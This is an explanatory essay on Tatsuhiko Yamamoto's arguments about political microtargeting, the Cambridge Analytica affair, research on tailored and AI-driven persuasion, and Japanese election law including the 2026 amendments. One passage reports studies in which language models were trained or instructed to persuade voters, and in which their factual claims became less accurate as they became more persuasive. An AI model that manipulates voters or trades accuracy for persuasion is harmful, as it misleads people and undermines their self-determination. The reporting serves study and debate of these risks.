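# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto on political microtargeting, Cambridge Analytica and elections

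## What happened in the Cambridge Analytica affair, and what does Yamamoto take from it?

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto (山本龍彦), born in 1976, is a professor of constitutional law at Keio University Law School in Tokyo. He writes about privacy, artificial intelligence, the power of large technology companies, and political microtargeting, which uses personal data to choose which political message each voter or small group of voters sees. He repeatedly uses the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and worked for American campaigns before the 2016 presidential election.

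Yamamoto came to the subject through genetics, having written his master's thesis on the privacy of genetic information. In a February 2024 lecture, he said the thesis left him preoccupied with probability, and with what happens to people's freedom to decide for themselves when others judge them by statistical odds. The text is in his contribution to *サイバーセキュリティと民主主義* ("Cyber Security and Democracy"), a booklet from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. The Science Council of Japan lists him as chair of a communications ministry working group on the integrity of information in digital space, a ministry study group on digital literacy, and a Digital Agency group on international data governance. His books include *AI and the Constitution* and *The Dilemma of the Attention Economy*. Since 2025 he has contributed to a Keio University series, which the university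 lists as *Monsterizing Platform Power and Law*. The "monsters" are platforms, meaning companies such as Meta, Google or LINE Yahoo that carry other people's content and decide who sees it.

### From data to message

Microtargeting rests on profiling, which means inferring a person's traits, preferences or likely behaviour from data about them. In a December 2017 discussion paper, *プロファイリングの法的諸論点（試論）* ("Legal Issues of Profiling"), Yamamoto (2017) took his definition from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about an individual. A shopkeeper sizing up a customer by eye does something similar, but Yamamoto thinks modern profiling differs in the quantity of data, its air of scientific objectivity, and how unexpected the clues can be. In one of his examples, a liking for curly fries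 correlates with intelligence.

Suppose a campaign wants to know which voters are anxious by temperament. It cannot give everyone a personality test, so it pays some people to take one and to hand over ordinary data about themselves, such as the pages they have "liked" on Facebook. An analyst then fits a statistical model that predicts test scores from likes. The model can estimate a score for anyone whose likes the campaign holds, even if that person never took the test. The campaign matches the scores to names on the electoral roll, sorts people into groups, and writes a message for each group.

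Marketers call this psychographic targeting when the inferred trait concerns personality or attitude rather than something like age or income. Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, liked to illustrate it with gun rights. Anxious voters would be shown a burglar at the window, and voters attached to tradition would be shown a father and son out hunting. The usual measure of personality is the OCEAN scale, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

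Much of modern targeting needs no psychology. A campaign can show two versions of an advert to similar people and keep whichever gets more clicks. Vian Bakir (2020), in *Psychological Operations in Digital Political Campaigns*, cites Donald Trump's digital manager, who claimed that his team typically tested 50,000 to 60,000 variations a day in 2016 with a tool that Facebook supplied.

### The affair

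Cambridge Analytica was formed in Delaware in December 2013 as part of the SCL group, a set of British companies that had worked on elections and for military clients. Around that time, its managers learned of research at the University of Cambridge in which an algorithm predicted people's scores on the OCEAN personality traits from their Facebook likes. The researchers claimed that, given enough likes, the algorithm could judge someone's personality better than their friends or even their spouse could.

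*Opinion of the Commission*, which Commissioner Noah Phillips wrote for the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the most detailed official account of what followed. Bloomberg Law reported the opinion on 6 December 2019 in *Cambridge Analytica Misled Facebook Users, FTC Finds*. Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint, so the commission accepted the facts as its own lawyers alleged them, without a contested hearing.

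SCL partnered with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge who already had a Facebook app. That mattered because Facebook's rules at the time let an app collect data from its users and also from their friends who had never used it. In April 2014, Facebook announced that it would end this access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research, and on 4 June 2014 signed a contract with SCL Elections to collect Facebook profiles in eleven US states, compute personality scores, and match them to voter records that SCL supplied.

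That summer a survey company recruited Americans in four waves and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and give the app access to their profiles. Half of them refused at first. Kogan and his clients then added an assurance that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which links to their profile, and their friends' names. According to Phillips, it collected data on 250,000 to 270,000 app users in the United States and 50 to 65 million of their friends, including at least 30 million identifiable American consumers. Facebook's worldwide estimate is up to 87 million people. The work cost the clients more than $500,000.

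Kogan trained his model on the people who had answered the survey and then applied it to their friends, who had not. He generally wanted at least ten likes before trusting a score. A second contract in January 2015 extended the work to the other 39 states.

Cambridge Analytica then sold voter profiling and targeted advertising. Its clients included Ted Cruz's campaign for the Republican nomination and, later, Trump's campaign. According to journalists whom Bakir cites, it gave the Trump campaign statistical models for finding likely supporters, whom the campaign then approached with Facebook adverts. The journalists also describe an effort in the last days of the race to discourage young women, African Americans and idealistic white liberals from turning out for Hillary Clinton.

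Press reports about the Facebook data appeared as early as December 2015, and Facebook demanded that Cambridge Analytica delete the data. The scandal broke in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former contractor, publicly alleged that the company had exploited the data. On 20 March, Channel 4 News broadcast undercover footage of Nix bragging about bribery and sexual entrapment as election services. The company was insolvent by May. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for deceiving users about their control over their data.

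In Britain, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, investigated the affair. Her office fined Facebook £500,000 and prosecuted SCL Elections, and after a separate referral Nix was disqualified as a company director for seven years. Her closing letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), is based on a review of 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. Three of her findings bear directly on how much Cambridge Analytica could do.

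- Its methods were mostly standard. Staff downloaded free, widely used software libraries and tried out the models that came with them. Denham saw no proprietary technology.
- Its predictions had some success on the people whose data had trained the models, and were probably much less accurate for everyone else. Internal messages showed staff who doubted the results and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The boast of 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults looked exaggerated.
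- Kogan's data on about 30 million US voters did go into the company's database, which it used to group people for possible political advertising. Denham suspected that some of the data served the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not establish which data, or in what part of it.

Denham also concluded that the data Kogan passed on could not have played a part in Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership, because it concerned American voters. Several newspapers and pro-Brexit figures took this as an acquittal. Byline Times (2020) objected that informed critics had never made the allegation she was rejecting, and that a letter of limited scope was not a full report. The objection is fair, though limited. Denham confirmed the unlawful handling of data and poor practice throughout, and her doubts were about how well the product worked.

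### Yamamoto's version

Yamamoto described the danger in his 2017 paper, which was written three months before Wylie's disclosures and does not name Cambridge Analytica. The paper builds on a Facebook experiment in which users saw a reminder to vote, alongside pictures of friends who had already voted, and became more likely to vote. Yamamoto argued that a platform could manipulate an election result by using political profiling to show that reminder only to one party's likely supporters. He borrowed the term for this, "digital gerrymandering", from the American law professor Jonathan Zittrain.

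By February 2024 Yamamoto was discussing a real case with a different mechanism. In the first of the lectures, he presents Cambridge Analytica as an instance of private power outgrowing the state. He describes the company as using Facebook data to profile users' psychological traits and habits of thought, picking out "people easily deceived by fake news", and steering their votes by showing them more of it. In the original Japanese, he reports this as a suspicion others have voiced, without asserting it himself.

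He then turns to Wylie's memoir, published in Japanese as *マインドハッキング* ("Mind Hacking"), which describes the method as a psychological weapon of mass destruction. Here he drops his earlier caution. He says we have come to understand that AI and algorithms make it possible to intervene deeply in the mind, above all in the process of cognition, and to control it. He concludes that we should ask who controls the algorithms, and his answer is the platforms. He names OpenAI as a likely future case and adds that Microsoft backs it.

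Yamamoto returns to the affair in two of the later lectures. In one he reports the view of Elena Chachko, a scholar of international law, that it was a turning point after which Facebook began to build up its own security staff. In the other he cites it as showing that platforms can take users' data and press each user individually to think differently. Whether or not platforms can do this, it is not quite what happened here. An outside company ran the scheme, using data that Facebook's rules had left within reach. In May 2014 Facebook even turned down Kogan's request for wider access, though it left his app running. The episode is good evidence that a platform's technical settings can expose the data of tens of millions of people who never agreed to it, but weaker evidence that a platform can change how people think.

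Ryosuke Nishida, 西田 (2018), drew a different lesson. In *ケンブリッジ・アナリティカ事件とその論点* ("The Cambridge Analytica Incident and Its Issues"), Nishida also discussed digital gerrymandering, but warned that technical regulation might damage the freedom of speech that a democracy depends on.

The detail about gullible voters seems to come from Wylie. Bakir quotes him telling a British parliamentary inquiry that if you can profile people prone to conspiracy theories, you can find more of them and surround them with false stories. Here Wylie, a former insider with a book on the subject, describes only what could be done. He also described experiments in 2014 on how to provoke prejudice in people with particular traits. Denham's letter does not corroborate his account. The scores she lists cover party leaning, how often and how consistently people voted, and personality. She mentions no score for susceptibility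 to false news, and no campaign that used one.

### Does tailoring persuade?

Nobody has measured the effect of Cambridge Analytica's adverts on votes, and probably nobody will, because the company is gone and there is no record of whom it targeted. Bakir regards the company's methods as a form of psychological warfare, but accepts that attempts to link such strategies to voting behaviour had found minimal effects by 2020. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) give a more general reason for doubt in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate of the effect of contact and advertising on whom people vote for in a general election was zero.

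Evidence that psychological tailoring works comes mainly from commerce. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues ran Facebook adverts that reached more than 3.5 million people. Adverts whose wording suited the audience's level of extraversion or openness, as inferred from likes, drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than adverts whose wording did not. Critics replied that Facebook's delivery system, rather than random assignment, decided who within each audience saw which advert, so the groups may have differed from the start. An effect on cosmetics purchases also does not show that tailored adverts can change votes.

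Political microtargeting is best judged against the single best message for everybody, which is what a campaign without personal data would send. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They tested real issue adverts on one sample of Americans, used machine learning to predict which advert would work best on whom, and then tested the predictions on new people. Where all the adverts aimed at the same policy attitude, targeting beat the alternative strategies by 70 per cent or more on average. But the advantage showed up mainly on one of the two policies, and sorting people by more than one characteristic brought no detectable further gain. If that holds generally, a campaign can get most of the benefit of targeting from a single crude trait such as party allegiance, and the thousands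 of data points in Nix's brochure added little.

Language models can write a different message for each reader at almost no cost, which removed a practical obstacle to microtargeting. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and had it write arguments for them in real time. Across 8,587 participants, the tailored messages shifted opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20. The difference was not statistically significant, so although tailoring does not seem to have helped, the result doesn't show that it hurt.

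Personal information may make a difference in conversation. Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, education, politics and a few similar facts, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the debates that had a winner. When it didn't have those facts, the researchers could not distinguish its performance from that of human debaters.

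By contrast, a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that using personal data to tailor messages added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect. The study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and instructing it well increased it by up to 27 per cent, chiefly by getting it to make more factual claims. As the models became more persuasive, those claims became less accurate.

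The effect extends to choices between candidates as well as abstract issues. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The version that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than video adverts usually achieve. All these studies used willing participants and relied on what they said afterwards, whereas a real campaign has to win people's attention first. But the models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may understate what current ones can do.

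Yamamoto's older example, the reminder to vote, has stronger evidence behind it than his newer one. Robert Bond, Christopher Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, checked Facebook users against public voting records after the 2010 congressional elections. Turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher among users who saw the reminder with their friends' faces than among those who saw no reminder. If a reminder with the same effect were shown to a million supporters of one party, it would produce about 4,000 extra votes, too few to matter in most elections but enough to decide a close one. Facebook did not select users by party in the experiment, so the partisan version is an extrapolation, but a platform could carry out every step.

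The evidence supports some parts of Yamamoto's 2024 account better than others. Official findings support his claims that Facebook users were profiled and that the purpose was political. The claim that Cambridge Analytica sought out people who were easily fooled rests on Wylie's account, and no measurement shows that votes were manipulated, so Yamamoto was right to hedge both claims. He does not hedge his broad claim about whoever controls the algorithms, which experiments from 2025 support better than the Cambridge Analytica affair does. In the largest of these, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the power to persuade came mostly from training and instructing the model, and hardly at all from holding personal data about the voter. Personal data mattered more in a much smaller study by Salvi and colleagues, where GPT-4 outperformed human debaters only when it had personal information about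 its opponent. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found that a small, freely available model, once trained to persuade, could roughly match a leading commercial one, so the trainer of a persuasive model does not have to be a giant platform.

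## Why does he think targeting harms voters and elections?

Yamamoto argues that political targeting takes away some of voters' control over how they form their views. He also argues that an election influenced by targeting may produce a winner without showing what the voters wanted. He develops the first argument at length in the last of his February 2024 lectures, but he has mostly just outlined the second, in slides for a government panel, and some of its steps come from his co-authors.

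### The voter

Yamamoto's argument about voters starts with how platforms make money. In the attention economy, services compete for people's time and sell it to advertisers. He traces the idea to the economist Herbert Simon and the term to Michael Goldhaber, who proposed it in 1997. People have limited free time, so a company that gives its content away can profit by holding their attention longer than its rivals do. Commercial television did the same, but Japanese broadcasters need a licence, and the Broadcasting Act requires them to be politically fair and not to distort the facts, while anyone with a smartphone can now compete for attention without those duties.

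Yamamoto thinks this competition is won by whatever gets a reaction before the user has time to think. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and reflexive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, and argues that platforms need to keep System 1 running. He points to the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, took from Facebook in 2021. According to Haugen, the company knew that hatred and anger held people's attention and did not stop it. Yamamoto says that he understands all this better than most people but still loses half an hour when he opens TikTok.

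Yamamoto takes the idea of users as a "captive audience" from Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who advised President Biden from 2021 to 2023. Wu writes of companies seizing attention without consent, and even of "cognitive impairment". Yamamoto reads this as a claim about freedom of thought, and so about self-determination, the right to make one's own decisions about one's life. He does not set out the argument in steps, but it runs roughly as follows.

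1. Platforms earn more the longer they hold each user, so they show each user whatever will hold that user longest.
2. What holds people longest tends to set off fast, reflexive thinking, and with personal data a platform can predict what will do so for each of them.
3. Someone else therefore chooses much of what users read, for commercial reasons, and users neither see the choice nor agree to it.
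4. To form political views of their own, people need to take in varied information freely.
5. So personalised feeds weaken voters' self-determination, and with it a democracy that relies on voters having views of their own.

A campaign that buys targeted adverts pays to use this system to reach people the platform has already sorted, while they are scrolling.

The idea of a "captive audience", which supports the third step, is much older than the internet. A lawyer in Osaka sued the city over commercial announcements in its subway cars, arguing that they violated a right not to hear unwanted messages and broke the city's contract to carry passengers in comfort. Japan's Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiff in December 1988. In a separate opinion, Justice Masami Itō accepted that people have an interest in not hearing unwanted messages and that passengers cannot easily escape them, but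 he thought passengers had to tolerate announcements of this kind. Passengers in Washington had lost a similar case in 1952.

The subway case illustrates Yamamoto's argument but gives it very little legal support. The plaintiff lost despite being literally captive between stations, whereas a phone user can put the phone away. But the feed is worse in one respect, because a user cannot see what it has left out or why, while everyone in the carriage heard the same announcement and knew it was an advert.

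For the fourth step, Yamamoto relies on the Repeta judgment. Lawrence Repeta, an American lawyer doing research in Japan in the early 1980s, attended a tax-evasion trial at the Tokyo District Court and repeatedly asked for permission to take notes. The presiding judge refused, but allowed reporters from the court's press club to do so. Repeta sued the state for damages and lost in the Supreme Court in March 1989, but the Court added that judges should normally let spectators take notes, and courts changed their practice. Yamamoto quotes the Court's reasoning under Article 21 of the constitution, which protects freedom of expression. The Court said that people need the chance to encounter and absorb varied opinions, knowledge and information to develop their own thought and personality, and that the free exchange of ideas in a democratic society also depends on this.

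The passage suits Yamamoto well because it links self-determination to democracy. But a judge stopped Repeta from taking notes, and platforms, unlike judges, are not part of the state. Yamamoto addresses this problem in the foreword to *AI and the Constitution*, the 2018 collection he edited. He argues that the constitution not only restrains the state but also obliges it to act so that constitutional principles hold in the market. Akemi Yokota (2019), an administrative lawyer at Chiba University, describes this argument in a review, *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学* ("Public Law for Keeping Efficiency and Economic Rationality Moderately in Check").

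In the lecture he adds that the Japanese state has long done this for information. It lets publishers fix the retail price of newspapers and books, subsidises their postage through a cheap mail class, and limits bias through broadcasting and campaign law. He makes the point partly to newspaper reporters who tell him the state should keep out of their business altogether.

A second and harder difficulty for Yamamoto is that the Court spoke of the *chance* to encounter varied information, and a personalised feed does not remove that chance, since users can still easily open a newspaper of any persuasion. He must therefore also claim that people who scroll through such a feed end up seeing less variety. Eli Pariser calls this narrowed range of information a filter bubble. Yamamoto says that the attention economy inevitably produces filter bubbles, but he offers no measurement of how narrow they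 are.

His chapters in *AI and the Constitution* contain another objection to profiling, which does not depend on what people see. Yokota explains that, for Yamamoto, the core of the constitutional principle of respect for the individual is freedom from the hold of the group and the capacity to design one's own life. Profiling puts a person in a segment of people with the same attributes and predicts that person's behavior from the segment's. Yamamoto holds that no list of attributes, however long, fully describes a person. On this view, a campaign that writes to "anxious homeowners over sixty" wrongs its readers a little even when everything it writes is true. But a printed leaflet for pensioners would wrong its readers too, so the principle alone cannot separate microtargeting from ordinary campaigning.

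### The election

Yamamoto devotes one page to democracy in *憲法調和的なAI社会は可能か* ("Is an AI Society in Harmony with the Constitution Possible?"), a set of slides for Japan's communications ministry. The slides are undated, but their file number on the ministry's website falls between those of the ministry's *報告書2017（案）* (2017), a draft report from June of that year, and an outline of the next report from 26 April 2018. So he may well have written them before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, and he does not mention the company.

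The page is a list of headings. It begins with filter bubbles and group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to grow more extreme when they talk mostly to each other. It then turns to digital gerrymandering, under which Yamamoto lists elections run as marketing, politicians turned into products, and a split between elections and governing that unsettles the legitimacy of politics. The last heading contrasts political representation with "data representation".

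Gerrymandering originally meant drawing constituency boundaries to favour one's own side. Digital gerrymandering, as in Yamamoto's earlier example of the selective reminder to vote, does not change the boundaries. The main worry is secrecy, as the title of Zittrain's *Facebook could decide an election without anyone ever finding out* indicates. Harumichi Yuasa (2017), in *デジタル・ゲリマンダーの法規制の可能性* ("The Possibility of Regulating Digital Gerrymandering by Law"), shows that the means already existed in Japan. On the day of the 2016 upper house election, Facebook showed Japanese users an election notice with a button to announce that they would vote. Facebook described this as a reminder for everyone, and Yuasa does not allege otherwise.

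Other writers have used the term more broadly. Yuasa also applies it to software that draws constituency boundaries, and Tomoko Nagasako (2019), in *デジタル・ゲリマンダーに対する日本がとるべき政策の検討* ("Considering Policies for Japan against Digital Gerrymandering"), uses it for foreign interference in elections. Yamamoto broadens it too, by including the marketing of elections. In Zittrain's case a platform changes who turns out to vote, whereas in marketing a party changes what people think they are voting for, and the platform may be indifferent to the result.

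Toshiyasu Sakata, in *一党独裁国家における政治マーケティング* ("Political Marketing in a One-Party State"), analysed 195 candidates in Japan's 2021 lower house election and concluded that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party managed its digital marketing deliberately and won votes by doing so. Sakata advises candidates to keep more followers than their rivals on each social network. But followers of the same account can see the same posts, so this marketing lacks the secrecy that makes targeting troublesome.

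Yamamoto does not explain on the slides how marketing leads to a loss of legitimacy. The argument below is one possible reconstruction, based partly on his co-authors' chapters in *AI and the Constitution*.

1. Winning an election gives a party the right to govern because voters could compare what the parties offered and choose between them.
2. A party that relies on personal data can show each group only the offer that this group will like.
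3. Other groups, rival parties and reporters do not see that offer, so nobody compares it with the rest.
4. The party can then win without a programme that its voters, taken together, ever chose, and its claim to govern is weaker.

The third step draws most on Eijiro Mizutani, who wrote the chapter on democracy. As Yokota reports it, Mizutani contrasts the "Daily Me", a newspaper that readers assemble for themselves, with the "Daily You", which an algorithm assembles from guesses about them. Unlike readers of a partisan paper, who share its pages and know they chose it, each reader of the Daily You sees a different paper and may take it for an unbiased picture of the world. Mizutani fears that this breaks up the "we" on which democratic decisions depend. Fumiko Kudo, who wrote the chapter on elections, extends this to campaigning, arguing that voters lose the space in which they hear the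 same things as parties replace mass marketing with personalised messages.

Suppose a party sends a different advert to each of three groups. It promises pensioners higher pensions, young employees lower pension contributions, and voters worried about the national debt that it will neither borrow more nor raise taxes. Leaving aside economic growth and cuts to other spending, the party can keep any two of these promises but not all three. Each promise is reasonable by itself, so no group has cause for suspicion. The party wins with a fifth of the electorate from each group, raises pensions, cuts contributions and borrows the difference. The debt-conscious voters know that the party deceived them. The others got what they wanted, but none of them voted for the borrowing that paid for it, so a government elected by a majority is carrying out a policy that no majority chose.

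The plan in this example depends on the three groups never comparing adverts, not on psychological profiling or unusual powers of persuasion. It is hard to keep them from comparing, because parties publish manifestos and debate on television, and one screenshot sent to a newspaper would spoil the plan. The damage is more likely when the promises are minor, or vague enough to clash without plainly contradicting each other.

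Constitutional lawyers have usually relied on the theory of the marketplace of ideas, which holds that harmful or false claims lose out once others answer them, so the government need not judge which claims are good. Yamamoto doubts that the theory still describes public debate. He argues that posts now compete for impressions and page views, and that a post can win without being persuasive or true. He also reports a conversation with the cognitive psychologist Shinsuke Shimojo, who believes that a faked video leaves an unconscious impression even on people who know it is fake. If Shimojo is right, a rebuttal cannot fully undo the damage. Targeting also means that the people best placed to answer a message may never see it.

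The last heading in the slides is about people missing from the data. Japanese lawyers speak of a "disparity in the value of a vote" when constituencies of different sizes elect the same number of members. Yamamoto applies the phrase to big data, where some people leave many traces and others hardly any. In *AI and the Constitution*, he gives the example of American officials who used smartphone data to find damaged roads. Richer districts supplied more data, and poorer ones were overlooked. He warns that people who do not appear in the data come to be treated as if they do not exist.

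This produces what he calls the privacy dilemma, in which people must either expose themselves to profiling by handing over their data or go unrepresented by withholding it. Some have good reason to withhold their data. In a scenario on the same slides, a student rejected by every employer's software wonders whether the cause was an online friendship with a civic activist or a "like" for a photograph of a foreign dissident. Collecting data without names would ease the dilemma, but Yamamoto notes that the more attributes a data set contains, the easier it is to identify the people in it.

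However, people who guard their privacy still have a full vote, and a party that ignores them can lose it. The worry is stronger once a government is in office and uses data to judge what the public needs. Officials do respond to such findings. Mizutani describes how Arakawa, a ward of Tokyo, began to consider new measures after software on a television programme linked the number of people in their forties living alone to suicides and other social problems.

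### Objections

Candidates have always told farmers one thing and shopkeepers another. In the round table after the lectures, a participant whom the booklet identifies only as a constitutional scholar made a similar point about commerce, noting that shop assistants used to judge customers by their shoes. The scholar answered that companies can now profile a person's state of mind precisely and deliberately trigger reactions in it. That answer depends heavily on psychological power, which the experiments on political persuasion give little reason to assume. Secrecy is a better reason to distinguish microtargeting from these older practices. A reporter could sit at the back of the farmers' meeting, but, as Yuasa points out, people targeted by a platform do not know that it has singled them out, and trade secrecy protects the algorithm that did so. Direct mail was private too, but printing costs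 limited the number of versions.

Yamamoto's own students raise a different objection, asking what is wrong with being surrounded by information they like. He replies that he owes the subject of his master's thesis to a book on genetics, outside his field of constitutional law, that he came across by chance in a bookshop. A feed built perfectly from his past reading would probably never have shown it to him. He concedes that a bubble is comfortable and reassuring, and that interfering with someone else's is a delicate matter. In his view, the disagreement is about whether happiness is a sum of pleasures or something more demanding, as in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. He does not say which part of the book he means, but it is most likely Rawls's view that a person's good lies in the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection, which may differ from what pleases them now.

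The bookshop story shows what a person inside a bubble can lose, but some people will reasonably accept that loss. The case against bubbles is stronger for elections, because a vote helps decide how other people live. Yamamoto touches on this only when he says that filter bubbles may suit oppressive governments. Someone who reads only agreeable novels harms nobody else, but a voter who has never heard the case against a policy may help impose it on people who have.

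The most awkward objection is that if Yamamoto himself takes a low view of human reason, it is hard to see what autonomy the feed takes away. He ends the lecture by saying that we should start from the limits of human reason. His model is Odysseus, who knew that he could not resist the Sirens' song and had himself tied to the mast. Yet in the first lecture he compared platforms to the medieval church partly because he thinks both take a low view of human reason. The Odysseus example answers part of the objection, since people can use a clear-headed moment to protect themselves from a weak one. But Odysseus chose to be tied up, and voters may not have chosen the restraints a legislature imposes on them.

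According to Yokota's summary, Kudo accepts in *AI and the Constitution* that the self-governing individual is a fiction, and argues that the law has to build institutions to sustain it because it does not arise naturally. Members of Yokota's study group objected that the public sphere and the marketplace of ideas were only ever ideals, and perhaps never described Japan at all. An ideal can still be worth defending, but the objection weakens any claim of decline. To show that targeting has made voters less autonomous, Yamamoto would have to compare them with voters of an earlier period, and he does not.

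### If targeting persuades only weakly

Several of these arguments hold even if tailored messages change few votes. The captive-audience argument does, because the passenger in Osaka complained only that there was no escape from the adverts, not that they worked. But without persuasion the injury is smaller, something like the one the Supreme Court told passengers to bear. The arguments about digital gerrymandering and data representation also hold, since the first doesn't require anyone to change their mind and the second doesn't involve persuasion.

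The case of the three promises is harder to judge, because the experiments on tailoring mostly varied the arguments for a single position. They did not test what happens when a campaign offers different people different policies. A party has little reason to send contradictory promises and risk exposure if one good message does almost as well as many tailored ones, but offering each group money may well win more votes than a better-chosen argument would.

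## How does Japanese law deal with targeted campaigning?

Japanese election law controls when people campaign, what materials they use and who may pay for advertising. It has no general rule on using personal data to choose who sees which message. The closest rule is a 2013 requirement that candidates and parties get people's consent before sending them campaign e-mail, and a 2026 act repeals it from March 2027.

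### The campaign rules

The Public Offices Election Act of 1950 governs elections from the Diet, Japan's parliament, down to village councils. The courts define campaigning as trying to win votes for a particular candidate in a particular election. Candidates may campaign only from the day they register until the day before the vote, usually 12 days for the lower house and 17 for the upper house.

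The Act strictly limits printed campaign material. It fixes the size and number of leaflets and posters and how campaigns may distribute them. A candidate in a single-seat lower house district, for example, may hand out 70,000 leaflets in no more than two designs. Door-to-door canvassing is illegal.

Yamamoto credits these campaign rules, along with broadcasting law, with limiting bias. The rules also make targeting difficult, whether or not legislators intended this, because a campaign with only two designs has little room to promise pensioners one thing and young workers another.

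Until 2013, a campaign message on a website counted as an unauthorised leaflet, so candidates stopped updating their blogs and Twitter accounts when the campaign began. The Diet lifted this restriction in April 2013, and the parties jointly wrote guidelines to the new rules. Almost anyone may now campaign on websites, social networks and video services, including any created in future. The limits on paper leaflets do not apply to a leaflet posted online, but printing it out and distributing it is still an offence.

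The law is stricter about e-mail. Only candidates and parties may send campaign e-mail, and only to people who gave them the address themselves. Recipients must also have requested or agreed to campaign mail, or subscribe to the sender's political newsletter and not have objected when told that campaign mail would follow. A party that buys a list of addresses from a broker cannot use it for campaign mail, even if it has been sending newsletters to those addresses. Offenders risk up to two years in prison and the suspension of their political rights. The guidelines justify these rules by the danger of spam, smears and impersonation, and do not mention profiling. But in practice the rules stop a party from using bought data to choose whom it e-mails.

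The rule has a large gap because it defines e-mail as messages that use the standard mail protocol or a telephone number. A private message on LINE or Facebook uses neither, so it legally counts as a kind of website. A party and its supporters can therefore send a different LINE message to every voter they can reach without asking them first.

### What parties may buy

Article 142-6 of the Act bans paid online adverts that campaign for a candidate or party by name. During the campaign period it also bans paid adverts that show the name but are worded to escape the ban, and those that show no name but link to campaign material. As an exception, parties, but not candidates, may pay for adverts that link directly to their own campaign websites, as long as the adverts themselves do not campaign.

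According to the guidelines, a local party branch may put its leader's name and photograph in such an advert without automatically turning it into campaigning, even though the leader is often the party's local candidate.

The article regulates what an advert shows, where it links and who pays, but not who sees it. Suppose a party wants to make the three incompatible promises described earlier, on pensions, contributions and the national debt. With leaflets, it would soon run out of designs, and rivals would pick up copies. With link adverts, it can ask a platform to show older users a picture of a pensioner and younger users a payslip, and send each group to a different page of the party's website. A reporter could find these pages because they are public, but the party does not have to reveal which voters it sent to each one.

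Advertising became an issue in the February 2026 election, though the complaint was about spending. Kwaak (2026) reported in *YouTube election ad spending in Japan draws calls for tighter regulation* that the leader of an influential minority party called the wealthy ruling party's advantage in YouTube spending unfair and even unconstitutional. The Act caps each candidate's campaign spending, but not a party's spending on its own political advertising. The constitutional claim looks hard to sustain, since every party has the same right to buy link adverts and parties have never had equal funds. But the dispute shows how much now depends on an exception the Diet made in 2013 for what the guidelines call banner adverts.

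The Act's most serious obstacle to a company like Cambridge Analytica is its rule that paying people to campaign counts as bribery, with narrow exceptions. Under the guidelines, a firm that plans the content of a campaign website on its own initiative is itself campaigning, so its fee is probably illegal even if the candidate approves every text. The same applies to consultants who devise their own campaign advice. A firm that decided which voters to approach and what to tell them would presumably run the same risk. But the offence covers only campaigning in the legal sense, so a party that pays for voter research and message testing months before an election can probably treat it as ordinary political activity.

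### The 2026 amendments

The 2026 amending act changes both the Public Offices Election Act and the law on how platforms handle harmful content, often called the Information Distribution Platform Act. It applies to elections formally announced on or after 1 March 2027, in time for the nationwide local elections due that April.

For campaigners, it makes three main changes.

- It abolishes the separate rules for e-mail, together with their penalties. Anyone who may campaign online may do so by e-mail, without the recipient's consent.
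- Anyone who posts campaign material containing images or video that AI has made or altered must label them as such. The duty also covers material against a candidate during the campaign. It does not cover trivial edits or pictures that nobody would mistake for real footage.
- People who use the internet in connection with an election must not harm its fairness by publishing falsehoods or distorted facts about candidates. Previously the Act only asked them to try to use the internet properly.

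The act attaches no new penalty to the second or third change, although an older provision already makes it a crime to publish falsehoods about a candidate to defeat them. The labelling duty covers only images and video, so it doesn't apply to text that a language model tailors to each voter, which is the kind of AI use closest to microtargeting.

The largest platforms also have a new duty to take measures suited to their service to reduce the harm to fair elections from illegal, false or distorted information, and from any other information likely to make elections less fair. The communications minister will publish guidelines on suitable measures, and may do so before March 2027. Platforms must describe their measures in the reports they already publish. The act creates no fine for platforms whose measures fall short, and no new power to give them orders.

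None of this deals directly with targeting. The article on paid adverts keeps its exception for parties, with only technical changes, according to the official comparison of the old and new wording. A party still does not have to disclose what it bought, what it paid or whom it targeted. The minister's guidelines could conceivably cover targeting under "other information", but the duty concerns harmful information, and a targeted message can be true. In Yamamoto's example of the selective reminder to vote, the reminder itself is harmless, and the harm would come from the same company that is responsible for preventing it.

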